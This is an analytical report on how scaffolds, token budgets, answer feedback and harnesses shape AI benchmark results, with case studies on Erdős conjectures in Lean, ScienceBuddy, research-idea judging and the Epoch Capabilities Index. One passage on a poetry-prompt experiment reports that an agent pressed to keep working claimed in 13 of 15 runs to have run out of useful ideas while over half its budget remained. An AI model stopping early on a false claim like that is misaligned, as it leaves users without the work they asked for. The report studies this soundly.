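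Someone asking a real question has no such signal, because marking the answer would require already knowing it. The exceptions are tasks that come with a check, such as a proof in a formal language or an exploit that either works or fails. The higher figure is realistic for those tasks, but not for an open question in history or medicine.

Even the 9.3 points overstate the benefit in ordinary use. In both conditions, a run counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct, so the evaluators were still using the answer key to choose among the model's answers. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A small pilot suggests that a model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing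 among its own answers.

Grading mistakes don't explain the gains from repeated attempts at Humanity's Last Exam. In a check against two stronger judges, the judge model that graded the exam accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

### How tokens rise with the length of the task

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. AISI measured this on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks, using the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve each one. The results roughly follow a power law:

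tokens = k × (human time)^b,

where k is a constant and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling the time a person needs therefore multiplies the tokens by 1.6 to 2.

AISI illustrates the law with a one-minute task that takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task that takes millions, and a week of work that takes billions. Token use rises much faster in these examples than under the fitted law. If an hour-long task takes 1 million tokens, the law gives about 17,000 to 57,000 for a one-minute task and 13 to 40 million for a 40-hour week. The examples may describe typical runs instead of those that use the fewest tokens, but they shouldn't be used to extend the law.

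The Last Ones is a useful check on the law because AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. If a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens, the law predicts that a 20-hour task takes 8 to 20 million. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, which is somewhat above the prediction but far below what one would expect from the examples.

The true exponent could also be higher than the fitted one. The data include only tasks that some agent solved within its budget, so the long tasks that would have needed the most tokens are missing.

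Tokens aren't the only limit on long tasks. If they were, increasing the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 to 50 million, would lengthen the time horizon at least 20-fold under this law, but the horizon of the best models rose about sevenfold. Two likely reasons are errors that build up over a long task and the information an agent loses when it summarises its work.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports evidence of that slowdown in coding agents. It rates solutions by Elo, a scale based on head-to-head comparisons, and plots the ratings against tokens used. If an agent starts from scratch each time and keeps its best attempt, its rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. After the first few context summaries, agents working in one continuous session improved no faster than agents making repeated fresh attempts. Expert human contestants improved faster than linearly on the same scale because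 they kept learning from earlier work.

On one packing problem, using a total of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355. On the usual Elo scale, the three-session solution would win about 82% of comparisons against the single-session solution and 89% against the ten-session one. Two evaluators could therefore get quite different results with the same model and number of tokens.

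### How much the scaffold changes the score

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. One scaffold, ReAct, alternated between reasoning and acting. Another wrote a full plan before acting, and the third divided planning, acting and reviewing among three roles. Five models tried 139 questions three times each.

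On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a technical fault at the provider and shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points.

ReAct also had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so the Opus gap mixes the effects of tools and organisation. The other two scaffolds shared the same tools, and in Starace's statistical model they helped Opus by almost the same amount. The tools may therefore matter more for Opus than how the scaffold organises the work. The effect of organisation is clearer for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 86% on the harder questions with the plan-first scaffold and 75% with the three-role one, using identical tools.

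Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. With the faulty runs excluded, this held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus had the largest gap between scaffolds. Models using ReAct made the most tool calls and wrote the most tokens on average, so using more tokens didn't ensure a better score.

A scaffold matters more for comparisons if it changes which model comes out ahead. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. With many tasks, their measure is approximately

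agreement = V_model / (V_model + V_match),

where V_model is the variance in ability between models and V_match is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better. If V_model is 4 and V_match is 1, agreement is 0.8. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't lower it, because the ranking stays the same.

Across nine benchmarks, agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Even so, the 95% range for Online-Mind2Web, from almost zero to 0.58, is entirely below the range for CORE-Bench Hard, which starts at 0.63.

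Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, were already very reliable, at 0.94 or above. A buyer can therefore use most leaderboards to find the best system, but they are often much less reliable for finding the best underlying model.

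Simple instructions can matter as much as the scaffold. In a June 2026 case study, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that made a smaller model produce poems suited to a hidden judge's taste. It could ask the judge to score a limited number of poems as it worked. Two changes together roughly doubled its final score at every budget. One was a prompt that told the agent high scores were possible and gave general advice on how to search for them. The other was to hand the work, with notes, to a fresh copy of the agent each time the old one tried to finish.

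Demanding more effort worked less well. When the scaffold repeatedly told the agent to work harder, the agent claimed in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half its budget left on average. When it had to use 95% of the budget before finishing, it wasted much of the remainder scoring large batches of poems from prompts it had already tested. A model may therefore leave a larger budget unused or use it poorly.

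### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the benchmark's organisers at ARC Prize, reports the model's results under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which lets a model save notes and carry them forward, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. With the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning and compacts long conversations, it scored 99.9% for $19,000.

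The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the games and effort settings solved in both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. A model without its earlier reasoning presumably has to work out parts of the same game repeatedly.

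OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% score to claim that the model "saturates" the benchmark. Many reports compared that score with the 7.8% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol was tested in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping earlier reasoning and compacting conversations tripled Sol's scores. If the tripling carried over to the organisers' own test games, Sol's 7.8% would rise to about 23%. The change would then add about 16 points to Sol's score and 37 to Astra's, although Sol's would rise by the larger factor.

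### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To compare two models, an evaluator should give them the same tasks, tools, feedback and rules for submitting answers, and plot their scores over the same range of budgets. Matching only the token budget isn't enough, because models can differ in price per token and in how quickly they use tokens. Testing at a single low budget also doesn't show what a newer model could do with a larger one.

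Using the same scaffold for every model can still bias a comparison, since the scaffold may suit one developer's models better. Testing each model in several scaffolds would show whether the ranking depends on the scaffold. Spreading the tasks across different benchmarks also helps. Hardy and colleagues estimate that taking a fixed number of tasks from nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of an overall ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

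An evaluator choosing a product should compare complete systems, each in its best setup, at the same cost. An evaluator estimating how much harm a model could do should use the strongest setup an attacker could plausibly build. In both cases the scaffold is part of what the evaluator is measuring, and Astra's 99.9% is a legitimate result for a system that keeps its reasoning.

Published evaluations often leave out the details needed to tell these cases apart. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on their benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 57 gave no limit on turns, and 28 didn't say how many answers a model could submit.

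When the setup supplies part of the answer, the score starts to measure the setup more than the model. This happens directly when evaluators tell a model which answers are wrong or use the answer key to pick the best of many attempts. The prompt in the poetry experiment gave milder help by including the fact that a near-perfect score was possible, which someone facing a new problem usually doesn't know. Keeping a model's own reasoning between turns is different because the model produced everything that is kept.

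Evaluators can test for this by running a much weaker model in the same setup. If its score rises almost as much as the stronger model's, the setup probably accounts for most of the gain. If only the stronger model improves, the setup is more likely revealing an ability the weaker one lacks, unless the test is too hard for the weaker model to show any gain.

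## Effort and measured performance in mathematics and science

In AISI's tests, larger token budgets raised models' scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but those benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, unlike research problems. Extra effort on a research problem can fail because the model lacks a fact or method it needs, because it gets no signal that an attempt has gone wrong, or because nobody can reliably identify its best attempt. Parts of mathematics avoid the last two difficulties because a computer can check a formal proof completely.

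### Open problems with a strict checker

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and AI systems have recently solved some of them. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* turns 68 conjectures that Erdős posed or promoted, all open in August 2026, into a benchmark. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. He required that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

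A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A separate program accepts a submission only if it settles exactly the stated conjecture without extra assumptions, so a plausible but faulty argument scores nothing. The model can test partial proofs in Lean as it works, which gives it reliable feedback. It can also run other software and search 476,000 mathematics papers, but it has no internet access. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

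A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent's setup, and its total rose to 5. The table combines all the attempts.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
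| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, from 1931, is probably the oldest Erdős problem that was still open. It concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

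The official score of two depends on a cost correction. Astra had no published prices at the time, so the software calculated its costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which are about half as high. Failed attempts therefore ran to about $550 before they stopped. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and counted only solutions that cost $300 or less, which excluded the $405 disproof of problem 1. The other 65 attempts failed even with nearly twice the intended budget.

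### What a larger budget bought

Adamczewski and Bloom didn't vary the budget systematically, but the costs give a rough idea of its effect. Only two of the six attempts at problem 74 would have finished within a $100 limit. At each limit, the sum of the success rates on the five problems is the average number of conjectures Astra would settle if it attempted each one once.

| Limit per attempt | Conjectures settled on average, out of 68 |
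|---|---|
| $100 | 0.3 |
| $200 | 1.2 |
| $300 | 2.0 |
| $500 | 2.6 |
| $700 | 2.9 |
| $1,500 | 3.2 |

Tripling the limit from $100 to $300 adds 1.7 conjectures, while raising it fivefold from $300 to $1,500 adds only 1.2. The true returns may fall more slowly, because some failed attempts probably stopped before reaching $1,500. The rows above $300 also depend on only four solutions to three problems. Astra had access to its remaining budget, so it might have behaved differently under another limit.

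Astra failed every attempt at most of the other conjectures, completing 172 attempts at 56 of them, or about three each. At 95% confidence, its average success rate on these is below 1.7% per attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues described this pattern, in which a tail of very hard problems makes a benchmark's average improve slowly. The measured success rates for problems 548 and 571 are probably too high. If Astra solves a problem once in 20 attempts on average, it will usually fail three times in a row, but if it succeeds once in those three attempts, its measured rate is one in three.

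Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, for less than $300 each time, while the other four models tried it once each and failed. If all ten attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of all six successes being Astra's would be 1 in 210. The weaker models didn't fail for lack of tokens, since $300 buys about twice as many tokens at Sol's prices as at Astra's.

With almost no budget, all five models would presumably have scored zero. At $300 per problem, Astra resolved two conjectures and the others resolved none, so model quality and effort compound here when gains are measured in percentage points. This can't be checked with ratios, because the starting scores are zero. As in earlier comparisons of released models, it is also unclear whether pre-training or RL enabled Astra to benefit from the extra effort.

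A failure on this benchmark doesn't always mean that the model couldn't do the mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model had disproved. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. Strict checking removes doubt about the answer, but a model could find such a proof and still run out of money while formalising it.

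### Announced results and uncounted failures

All of Astra's attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture it settled. The 14 successful attempts cost less than $4,600 in total, or about $330 each. If Epoch AI had published only the successes, Astra would have seemed more than 100 times cheaper.

Companies usually announce their successes without saying how many attempts failed. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that only AI's successes become public, and that the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human guidance often stay private. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented ten results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. In *1st August 2026*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) understood OpenAI to have spent less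 than $2,000 on each, at Sol's token prices. He noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Even if the figure is exact, it can't be compared with Epoch AI's $44,000, which includes the cost of failed attempts.

In October, OpenAI made a much larger release of over 700 proofs, which settled many of the benchmark's 68 conjectures at once, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). By 29 October, people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68, or 25%. TNW counted 722 manuscripts in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* and reported OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

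The rise from 3% to 25% in two months doesn't measure how much better the newer model is. Astra's 3% comes from one attempt per problem at a fixed price, while the 25% includes solutions from anyone, with any number of attempts and any amount of help. To show how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from greater effort, OpenAI would have to publish the full list of problems it tried and what it spent on each, or let Epoch AI run the model under the benchmark's rules.

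Someone also has to choose which problem to give the model, and the accounts rarely mention this effort. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes an open problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved for users Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. Epoch AI then ran other models on the same problem in its own scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it at least some of the time, as did GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on very high effort settings. Similarly, thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a claim that Sol and Fable have both reproduced one of OpenAI's ten results, the existence of nonsofic groups, in their ordinary chat interfaces.

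In these cases, older models already had the ability, but nobody had yet asked them the right question. An announcement can therefore make a new model seem further ahead than it is. Problem 74 is an exception, since only Astra solved it, although all five models had the same question and a similar budget.

### Proofs that people have to check

In First Proof, a challenge built on problems from mathematicians' unpublished research, models write ordinary proofs, as most mathematicians do, rather than proofs in Lean. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, a pool of 30 referees examined 39 submissions from four AI systems to ten problems, with two or three referees for each. Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that passed.

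That came to roughly 80 to 120 reviews for about one attempt per system and problem. With 100 attempts each, at least 8,000 reviews would be needed. The models could easily generate the extra proofs, but the referees couldn't review them all, so parallel attempts are of little use here unless a machine can first discard most of the bad proofs.

Some benchmarks use a computational check that doesn't prove the answer correct. HorizonMath, for instance, accepts a proposed formula if its value matches a known number to high precision. It also relies on a language model to reject answers that copy the number into the formula. FrontierMath: Open Problems withdrew two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs wouldn't reliably recognise a correct solution. Its makers estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so more effort can't raise the score on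 those.

Google's approach is to spend more computation on reviewing. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a workbench in which several agents, all running on standard Gemini models, help a mathematician with a research project. One example is a variant of the moving sofa problem that asks for the largest shape that can get around both left-hand and right-hand corners in a corridor.

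1. A coordinating agent discusses the question with the mathematician and proposes goals, which the mathematician edits and approves.
2. It starts a separate line of work for each goal. In the example, one agent searches for methods behind earlier bounds, another designs and tests a program, and a third runs the program at scale on many machines.
3. Other agents review the results. When a review stalls on part of an argument, the system marks that passage for the mathematician to inspect.
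4. The system keeps a record of failed approaches, so that neither the agents nor the mathematician repeat them.

The proofs are informal, so another model's review can't guarantee that they are correct. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the writer may also miss the same kinds of errors. The team suggests that a formal prover could give more confidence where existing Lean libraries cover the subject.

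The workbench, a system of many agents built on Gemini, scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest tier. This was the highest score of any AI system as of May 2026. The team didn't train the models specially, so any gain over Gemini's own score counts as elicitation. But the agents also use many more tokens than a single answer does. Testing whether their organisation matters would require comparing the workbench with plain Gemini given the same amount of computation, for instance in repeated attempts followed by a vote. The score also covers only problems with a definite answer, whereas the workbench is mainly meant for open research, where the mathematician can redirect it at any time.

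### Training the model and its scaffold in turn

In natural science, a model often needs facts that it can't derive by reasoning, such as which genes belong to a particular set. A better way of looking them up might help. In *ScienceBuddy*, Xue, Zhong and colleagues (2026) worked on both the model and its scaffold. Their test questions cover reading scientific papers, searching biological databases, finding faults in laboratory protocols, and identifying the genes and variants behind a trait.

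The model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. In each of three cycles, the team first kept Qwen's weights fixed while GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, studied Qwen's failures and suggested changes to its instructions. They tried ten such steps and kept the version that scored best on a validation set. Then they kept the scaffold fixed and trained Qwen with 20 RL updates.

| Cycle | Validation score before scaffold search | After scaffold search | Mean RL reward, first half | Second half |
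|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 38.8% |
| 2 | 34.4% | 46.7% | 44.1% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 61.1% | 70.0% | 57.8% | 69.8% |

On a separate test set, single-attempt accuracy rose from 42.2% to 73.3%. Problems that only the final system solved made up 33.3% of the set, and those that only the original solved made up 2.2%. Xue and colleagues don't give the size of the test set, but the percentages fit 45 problems or a multiple of 45. Even with only 45, the system would have gained 15 problems and lost one, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

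The scores within each cycle are less reliable. The validation percentages are consistent with a set of 90 tasks, and picking the best of ten noisy scores favours lucky ones. If ten scaffolds all had a true accuracy of 39% and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 8 points above that on average. Using the same tasks for all ten reduces this effect, but the first cycle's gain of 5.5 points could still be mostly luck. Luck would also help explain why the second cycle started 10 points below where the first search had ended, even though the model had been trained with RL in between.

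The changes to the scaffold suggest what the model had been missing. In a separate experiment, Xue and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and raised its validation accuracy from 31.1% to 51.1% by changing only its instructions. The selected version included instructions for inspecting the structure of a database, looking up individual records, checking whether a gene belongs to a set, and submitting an answer explicitly. These instructions help the model find facts that were already in its files and prevent avoidable failures such as a missing answer, but they add no biological facts.

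GPT-6 Astra wrote those instructions, so some of the gain comes from knowledge that a stronger model supplied about how to do the work. The rules forbade it from including answers to particular tasks, but a developer without access to a stronger model might still gain less.

RL alone, with the original scaffold, also raised the model's pass@4 from 48.3% to 67.8%. Pass@4 is a different measure from the accuracy used in the scaffold experiment, so the two gains can't be added together or compared with the 31-point gain from doing both.

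ScienceBuddy is therefore good evidence that scaffold improvements and RL can each raise performance on science tasks, but it doesn't test whether they compound. That would take four scores, and Xue and colleagues report two: the original model in the original scaffold and the final model in the final one. If the original model scored 55% in the final scaffold and the final model scored 60% in the original one, the separate gains would be about 13 and 18 points, which add up to the whole improvement. If those scores were 48% and 52%, the separate gains would account for only half of the improvement, and the other half would come from combining the two changes. The team could settle this by running its saved versions in the two missing combinations, without further training.

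### Effort on research ideas

Research ideas are harder to score than answers to questions, because a good idea must be both new and useful. *AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked models for a testable hypothesis of 80 to 150 words in each of 40 narrow research fields. In one condition, a model read a fixed list of papers and answered in one pass. In the other, it got only the name of the field and could make up to ten calls to a literature search tool. Three language models scored each idea from 1 to 10 on five qualities, after retrieving earlier papers to check whether it was new. Two of these judges were also among the models tested, but excluding the scores judges gave their own model families barely changed the results.

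Across 28 mostly open-weight models, searching raised the average overall score by 0.34 points. The overall score is a weighted average of the scores for each quality.

| Quality | Weight | Change with search | Contribution to the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 2 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| Impact | 1.5 | +0.23 | +0.06 |
| Feasibility | 1 | +1.21 | +0.22 |
| Clarity | 0.5 | +0.63 | +0.06 |
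| Specificity | 0.5 | +0.58 | +0.05 |

About two-thirds of the gain from searching came from improved feasibility. The change in the ideas' originality was too small to distinguish from chance. Mo and colleagues think the papers gave models concrete methods and datasets to work with.

Among the 28 models, the weakest quarter lost 0.18 points from searching and the strongest quarter gained 0.76. This apparent compounding of model strength and search did not hold when Mo and colleagues added the leading closed models.

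| Model | Fixed reading list | Own search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 4.34 | 3.84 | −0.50 |
| GLM-5.1 | 5.13 | 6.33 | +1.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.78 | 6.79 | +1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.89 | 7.14 | +0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.90 | 6.88 | −0.02 |

The correlation between a model's score with the reading list and its gain from searching was 0.69 for the original 28 models. For all 63 it was 0.18, which is consistent with no relationship. The strongest models may already write practical, specific proposals without searching, or the scoring models may fail to recognise further improvement. Mo and colleagues say they can't tell these explanations apart.

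More searching of the same kind made little difference. When the team raised the limit from 5 calls to 20 for five models, the average score rose only from 6.56 to 6.60, although one small model gained 0.45 points between 10 calls and 20. When allowed 20 calls, the models used 21% to 38% of them. But the share a model used was unrelated to whether a higher limit helped it, so stopping early doesn't explain the flat scores. The small model that gained made fewer calls than three of the other four.

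The team also tried a more elaborate scaffold, in which a panel of simulated experts runs a thought experiment on the draft and suggests repairs. It raised the score of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model by 0.61 points but barely changed the scores of two stronger DeepSeek models. In samples of their reasoning, the stronger models made similar checks unprompted, so the scaffold may partly substitute for training that instills this habit.

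The simplest alternative, generating three ideas and keeping the best, matched or beat the thought experiments with the same total compute. The scaffold's average gain was also no longer statistically significant once Mo and colleagues corrected for the number of designs they had tried. Comparisons of scaffolds need to control for compute, because almost any scaffold looks useful next to a single attempt that uses a fraction of its tokens.

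### Whether the judge can recognise a good idea

Keeping the best of three ideas helps only if the judge can identify it. In 100 pairs of computer science ideas, Mo and colleagues' scoring models agreed with the majority of human annotators 77% of the time. They agreed on 96% of the 27 pairs where the difference was large and on about 70% of the rest. The annotators also often disagreed with one another on close pairs, so some of the remaining error may be theirs.

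An early version of the judge made a much worse mistake: it scored landmark papers below the models' ideas. The papers, which the team had rewritten in the same format as the models' ideas, averaged 4.78, while the models' ideas averaged 5.20. The judge recognised the landmark ideas from its training data and marked them down as familiar. It also overrated fluent combinations of existing ideas because it could not match them to any earlier paper. A system that used this judge to choose among ideas would tend to discard the best ones.

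After seven rounds of changes, including the addition of a search for earlier papers, the judge gave a set of award-winning papers an average score of 7.71, compared with 6.33 for ideas from the best open-weight model. The judge still works much better in some fields than in others. Landmark papers scored 1.50 points above the strongest model's ideas in computer science, but only 0.28 above in biology. In fields with a dense literature, the search turns up related earlier work for almost every idea, so a real advance and a plausible variation get similar scores.

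A flat score in biology could therefore mean that extra effort didn't improve the ideas, or that the judge failed to detect the improvement. Mo and colleagues think the most important missing check is a study in which experts rate the originality of ideas in their own fields. But experts would still be judging proposals, and only an experiment can show whether a proposal works.

### When knowledge and feedback aren't enough

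Mo and colleagues tested whether missing knowledge was limiting the models' ideas by varying their access to papers in ten of the fields. Models with no papers and no search tool averaged 4.82. Those given a fixed reading list averaged 4.72, a difference that could be due to chance, and those that did their own searches averaged 5.05.

In another test, the team gave each model the papers it had found in its own search as a fixed reading list. The score was only 0.08 points higher than with the original list, a difference that could again be due to chance. Letting the model search for itself added another 0.26 points, so the benefit came mostly from the process of searching rather than from the papers found. A model that searches can follow up on what it has just read and revise its idea. It also gets several more turns to think, so some of the benefit may come from extra test-time compute,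 which the experiment doesn't separate from the search itself.

This is consistent with the ScienceBuddy results. A question about whether a gene belongs to a set has one answer, which a model can give if it finds the right record. A research idea doesn't depend on any single record, and models may already know enough about a field to propose something reasonable.

The results on the Erdős problems are harder to explain. Astra failed to settle 63 of the 68 conjectures, even though it had a large library of mathematics, reliable feedback from Lean and a judge that wouldn't accept a bad argument. The library may not have helped much. Adamczewski and Bloom report that on OEIS Open, a benchmark of other open conjectures, neither the same collection of papers nor the same type of agent improved accuracy over a basic agent with few tools. The effort of formalising a proof may account for some of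 the failures, but mathematicians have failed to solve many of these problems for decades, and Astra most likely never found the idea it needed.

Lean's feedback is also limited because it confirms each step of a proof but doesn't reward an approach that would work if the model pursued it. A model can prove many correct lemmas that don't help prove the theorem. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Choosing a promising lemma, like choosing a promising hypothesis in biology, requires a judgement about quality that a proof checker can't make.

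## How much each layer has contributed to recent progress

Released models provide a rough natural experiment. OpenAI's loss series measures pre-training alone, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures what finished models can do. If the index rises while the loss stays flat, the most likely causes are post-training and test-time compute.

### How the index works

A benchmark can only separate models that score well above 0% and well below 100% on it, and new models soon leave that range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, therefore joins many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

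score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))).

This is an S-curve on which a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability from there. A program then looks for the values that best fit the known results, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still get comparable capability estimates, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

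The ECI's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so it sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor. If a benchmark's slope were 0.1, for example, ten points would multiply the odds by 2.7, raising a model's success rate from 50% to 73%, and another ten would raise it to 88%. Gains that compound only when measured in percentage points are therefore additive on this index.

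Index points also correspond roughly to the length of task a model can complete. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points.

### A flat loss and a rising index

In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-5.2 scores 153.3. If five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, that 27-point rise corresponds to more than five doublings. Yet on thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart, the base model's loss hardly changed between the two.

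The timing of the gains also suggests that pre-training was not their main source. OpenAI's models gained only 3 points from GPT-4 to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The full version of the reasoning model o1 came out a month later and scored 13 points higher than that. GPT-5.2, released about a year after o1, scored another 11 points higher.

DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison because Epoch AI lists the same pre-training run for all four versions below. The scores come from the September data.

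| Model | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | January 2025 | 139.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 137.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (reasoning) | May 2025 | 142.0 |

Post-training and longer reasoning together raised one base model's score by as much as 9 points. The V3 update gained 4 of these points without becoming a reasoning model, so longer reasoning can't account for the whole gain.

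Several other things could explain part of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

- The loss chart may hide real progress in pre-training, because of the change of tokenizer and the small test set discussed earlier.
- OpenAI measured the loss on code. Better data on science or mathematics could raise the index without making the model better at predicting code.
- OpenAI may have reached the same loss with a cheaper model. It could then afford more RL and more reasoning, and pre-training would deserve some of the credit for both.
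- Evaluators may have used better tools and scaffolds for newer models. Many of the index's scores come from outside sources whose setups differ.
- Developers may have trained for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. The Rosetta Stone paper found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

These effects could account for many of the 27 points gained over almost three years. They less convincingly explain a jump of 13 points in a month, or DeepSeek's gains from a single pre-training run. The record is therefore good evidence that post-training and test-time compute together produced much of the progress between 2023 and 2025, though we can't calculate a percentage from it.

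### The speed-up in 2024

Epoch AI also used the index to test whether progress had sped up. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend to the scores of the 17 models that held the record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit put the bend on 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The later slope is 1.85 times the earlier one (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.1), which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration.

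Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models and a growing focus on RL, although the interval for its estimated date ends in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview in September. This mismatch could come from the method, which forces the trend lines before and after the speed-up to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, the second line has to start early to reach the higher level.

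A later analysis supports this account. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and found that reasoning models rose 14 points a year and the others 6. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, the reasoning line was almost 5 points above the other. The two lines would cross in about February 2024 if extended backwards, so a jump in September could produce a bend at roughly the April date.

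Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight possible growth curves to early data and compared how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall, although several smoothly accelerating curves also did well.

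Progress on a fourth measure, the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on working under these conditions. If better pre-training had caused the general acceleration, progress on WeirdML should probably have sped up too. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which could be too little to show a change.

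Epoch AI doesn't divide the speed-up between RL and test-time compute. Developers increased both at about the same time and in the same models, which also began to write reasoning tokens. The three measures that accelerated also focus more on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and RL works best.

### Progress since the loss began to fall again

OpenAI's base-model loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3 in February 2026, while RL and test-time compute have kept growing. If the layers compound, the index should now be rising faster. The table shows several ways to calculate the index's yearly rate of increase from Epoch AI's September data.

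| Models compared | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Record holders, o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro (fitted line) | September 2024 to December 2025 | 13 |
| Record holders, GPT-5.3 Codex to Claude Fable 5 (fitted line) | February to June 2026 | 19 |
| Record score from GPT-5.2 Pro until the data end | December 2025 to 1 September 2026 | 10 |
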